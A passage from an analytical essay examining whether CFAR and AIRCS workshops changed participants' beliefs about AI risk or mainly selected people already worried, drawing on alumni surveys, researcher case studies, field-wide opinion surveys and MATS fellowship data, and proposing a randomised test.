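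Keys saw that some of the improvement might come from people learning which answer sounds best. The workshop taught participants to think ahead about what might go wrong with a plan, and those who later said they did this more may only have learned that they should. Answers to a question about AI risk would have been open to the same doubt, particularly if the question came from an organisation that recruited for MIRI. CFAR was also surveying two friends of each participant, before the workshop and about a year later, which offered a possible way round the problem. The friends could have reported what the participant said about AI at home, where there was no recruiter to please.

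Missing replies probably didn't skew the results much. Keys followed up with people from the two most recent workshops until 88 percent had answered, and their average improvement was the same as the whole group's.

### Counting careers

In its next studies, CFAR looked at what its alumni did for a living, which was partly what its funders wanted. Open Philanthropy said that when it decided whether to renew its 2016 grant, it would consider whether CFAR had published figures on its impact, especially on significant changes in alumni's plans. In *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR committed to tracking the changes of plan that participants reported. Because the renewal depended partly on changed plans, CFAR had good reason to count them, but less reason to ask whether participants had first changed their minds about AI.

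CFAR surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and again, with an expanded version, in June 2017. Its staff read each reply and decided whether the person was on a path likely to do a lot of good, whether that path was substantially better than the old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant part in the change. CFAR (2017) judged that 159 of its 894 alumni met all three conditions. Fifteen of them had worked at MIRI or collaborated with it, and another 28 were taking steps towards a technical career in AI safety but had no job there yet. The largest group, 32 people, had mainly given money. About half the alumni never replied. The survey had no comparison group, and the published results don't include anyone's beliefs about AI before and after.

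The 2017 report contains the best published evidence for selection. That July, CFAR asked to interview 29 of its highest-impact alumni, and it later profiled 22. It chose 12 of the 22 for their work on AI safety. All 12 had known about AI safety before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them. Some had already done research with MIRI.

This finding is more convincing for two reasons. CFAR dropped five of the 29 because it didn't seem to have affected their paths much, so the remaining group leaned towards people it had influenced. People are also less likely to misremember a research collaboration than an old opinion. But the finding covers only twelve people, all of whom CFAR chose as successes. CFAR might also have convinced the other four that the danger was real, or any of the twelve that MIRI was tackling it in the right way, since people can know about AI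 safety without accepting MIRI's view of it.

CFAR also asked alumni how it had influenced them. Interviewers had them describe what they would be doing if they had never come across CFAR, partly to make them less tempted to credit CFAR out of politeness. Alumni commonly said that they had thought harder about their choice of career, understood their own motives better or made friends in effective altruism. The common answer closest to a change of belief was that they found it easier to take existential risk seriously without feeling overwhelmed.

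Figures for all alumni support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Among people who had been involved in effective altruism or the rationality community before CFAR, 32 percent met the three conditions, compared with 14 percent of the rest. CFAR estimated that a place on an AI-focused program, such as the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), led to about 3.3 times as much added impact as a place at a mainline workshop. But MSFP admitted people who were already serious about alignment, so the difference may be due as much to the participants as to the teaching.

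### What MIRI's researchers guessed about themselves

*Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) collects estimates by several people at MIRI of what they would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire thought that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30 percent to about 60 percent, though he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such a question. Jessica Taylor had been planning to do machine learning research at Google when she came to a workshop in January 2015. She put the chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR at somewhere between 10 and 50 percent.

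Scott Garrabrant had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a graduate student before he attended the 2015 MSFP. He left so keen to join MIRI that he finished his doctorate in five months. Without the program he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken a university post instead. Benja Fallenstein had also worked with MIRI before her first CFAR workshop, and MIRI had discussed hiring her. She couldn't bear the idea of leaving her doctoral program until a conversation with a CFAR staff member helped her work out why, and she found she could fix the problems.

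These events mattered a great deal to MIRI, which had only six research fellows at the start of 2017. Yet none of the four is described as learning at a workshop that AI is dangerous. Instead, they became more willing to take the job, or took it sooner. The invented example doesn't account for this effect separately. If a workshop persuades people who already agree with MIRI to work there, the share of believers among MIRI's hires goes up, even though the workshop hasn't changed anyone's opinion of AI.

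Victoria Krakovna, by contrast, hadn't given much thought to AI safety before she attended one of the 2011 camps that led to CFAR. There she met people from Boston, where she was about to start a doctorate, and conversations in the rationality community there helped lead her to take the risk more seriously. She went on to co-found the Future of Life Institute and join DeepMind's safety team. A survey on the last day of the camp would have missed her change of mind. She thought she would have been less likely to get so involved with the Boston group without the people she met through CFAR, so the camp deserves some credit for the change even if it didn't come from what the camp taught.

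CFAR published these stories to show donors and others what it had achieved, and probably chose them for that purpose. Including cases in which CFAR made little difference would have helped readers judge how typical the published stories were.

### What drew people into the field

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a broader survey, which Open Philanthropy ran among people in several organisations from September to November 2020. It concerned "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the distant future and includes work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to do an unusual amount of good in their careers, and 217 of them (about 90 percent) replied. It paid each respondent $200, or gave the money to charity, for answering questions that took about three hours.

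Survey respondents reported what had most increased the good they could expect to do. The survey didn't measure their beliefs about AI before and after any event, and it had no comparison group. Rose pointed out that it mostly recorded success stories. Someone who went to an AIRCS workshop, found the arguments weak and returned to ordinary programming would not have been invited to take the survey.

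Open Philanthropy placed CFAR in a second tier of influences, which did very well on some measures and less well on others. Respondents could name any four factors, including their parents or their own character. Fewer than sixteen of the 217 named CFAR, but it still ranked fourth among the organisations, people and writings they mentioned. Yudkowsky's writings were in the top tier, which fits the evidence from earlier years that many recruits had absorbed much of MIRI's view by reading. The survey can't show how much AIRCS contributed by itself, because Open Philanthropy followed Salamon's recommendation to split the credit for mentions of AIRCS or MSFP equally between MIRI and CFAR.

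Surveys that ask people to look back can mislead in two directions. Rose warned that respondents may remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their present ones than they were. Someone converted by a workshop might sincerely report having always been worried about AI, and would look like a case of selection. People may also credit an organisation because they like it. Open Philanthropy suspected that this happened when it showed respondents a list of 34 influences and asked which had helped them. In a sample of fifty people, about a fifth chose something from the list over an organisation or piece of writing that they had earlier named, unprompted, as one of the most important factors in their lives.

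### Opinions at MIRI and elsewhere

Only one of these surveys included direct questions about the danger of AI, and it took place after the workshops had ended. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports the answers to two questions sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university research centres, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (38 percent) replied. One question was how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent.

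Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, later broke the answers down by employer. The median answer was 70 percent among the five people who said they worked at MIRI and 26 percent among those who named another employer. All of them had chosen to work on the dangers of AI, so whatever brings people into the field in general can't explain why MIRI's staff were so much more pessimistic.

The difference could still have arisen because MIRI attracted the gloomiest people in the field, made its staff gloomier, or lost its more hopeful staff. Bensinger asked each person once and didn't ask how they had come to their job or what they had thought before. He wrote to seventeen people at MIRI, and the five who identified themselves may have been the most worried. Some of the engineers MIRI hired through AIRCS may also have left by then, since several staff departed when its main research project failed.

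The survey also tested how well Bensinger, at MIRI, knew the rest of the field. In 2017, after talking to a researcher elsewhere, he had predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10 percent chance of a permanent disaster caused by unsolved technical problems. When he asked a similar question in 2021, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58 percent) gave a figure that high. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he also doubted that his prediction had been right when he made it.

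### The same problem in other organisations

In *The People Make the Place* (1987), the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model. In this model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, employers choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave. Over some years, these steps together make the staff more alike than any one step would. Schneider thought this could harm an organisation, because people who are too similar may fail to notice when they need to change.

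The model also includes people leaving, which the invented example left out. If the one doubter among the 20 hires resigned, agreement would rise from 95 to 100 percent.

But organisations can also change the people who join them, and to see how much, researchers have to measure people before they join. In *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (2012), Joshua Jackson and colleagues followed young German men from high school, some of whom later joined the military. The future recruits were already less agreeable, less anxious and less open to new experiences than their classmates. After training, they also scored lower on agreeableness than a control group, and the difference remained five years later.

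These men were disagreeable after they left the army partly because of their training and partly because of the sort of person who enlists. Someone who met them only then might have wrongly blamed just one of these causes. Similarly, evidence that MIRI's recruits were already worried about AI doesn't rule out that the workshops made them more worried. The comparison is limited, because military training lasts much longer than an AIRCS workshop, and opinions about AI are probably easier to change than personality.

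### What today's fellowships report

MATS, the training program where Scher did research before joining MIRI, now places about 120 fellows at a time with AI safety researchers. It surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 responded. MATS (2026) analysed the 106 whose latest cohort was recent enough to match its application records. Its table shows that at least 83 percent of respondents in every cohort reported working at an AI safety organisation, but its written summary gives a lower range of 50 to 80 percent or more. Some cohorts had only a handful of respondents, and MATS cautioned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

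Alumni also said how the program had helped them. The most common answers were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger résumé (30), professional contacts (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). None of the answers MATS lists is about a change of mind about AI. The survey can therefore help show whether a fellowship might lead to a job, but not whether fellows were already worried about AI when they arrived. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship presumably want to work in AI safety, and some of them would have done so without MATS.

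Other programs publish less. According to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review posted on the EA Forum, BlueDot Impact has raised $35 million and advertises that a quarter of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months". BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the figure is based on. AI Safety Camp, which has never had more than $300,000 a year, paid for an outside assessment and published all of it, including the least favorable estimate. Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to follow-up studies. *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes how Animal Advocacy Careers tracked people over time to compare its advice calls with its online course.

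MATS could find out much more than CFAR did because it rejects so many applicants. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, around 600 reached the last stage, and about 120 received offers. Applicants who narrowly missed an offer are probably much like those who narrowly got one. If an outsider asked both groups how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, once when they applied and again a year later, the difference in how much their answers changed would be a fair estimate of the fellowship's effect on its fellows' beliefs. The outsider would have to hide the answers from the people choosing fellows, or applicants would say what they thought MATS wanted to hear.

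CFAR and MIRI could have run a similar test on AIRCS without turning anyone away. Keeping people out of a workshop for a year was too expensive in 2014, but by 2018 AIRCS workshops ran every month or two. The organisers could have randomly assigned qualified programmers to spring or autumn workshops and asked both groups about AI in the summer. Over two years there were about 240 places. If 240 different people had filled them, half in each group, and the workshops had raised the share who held MIRI's view from 60 to 75 percent, as in the invented example, the gap would have been about two and a half times its standard error, which would have given the test a good chance of detecting it.
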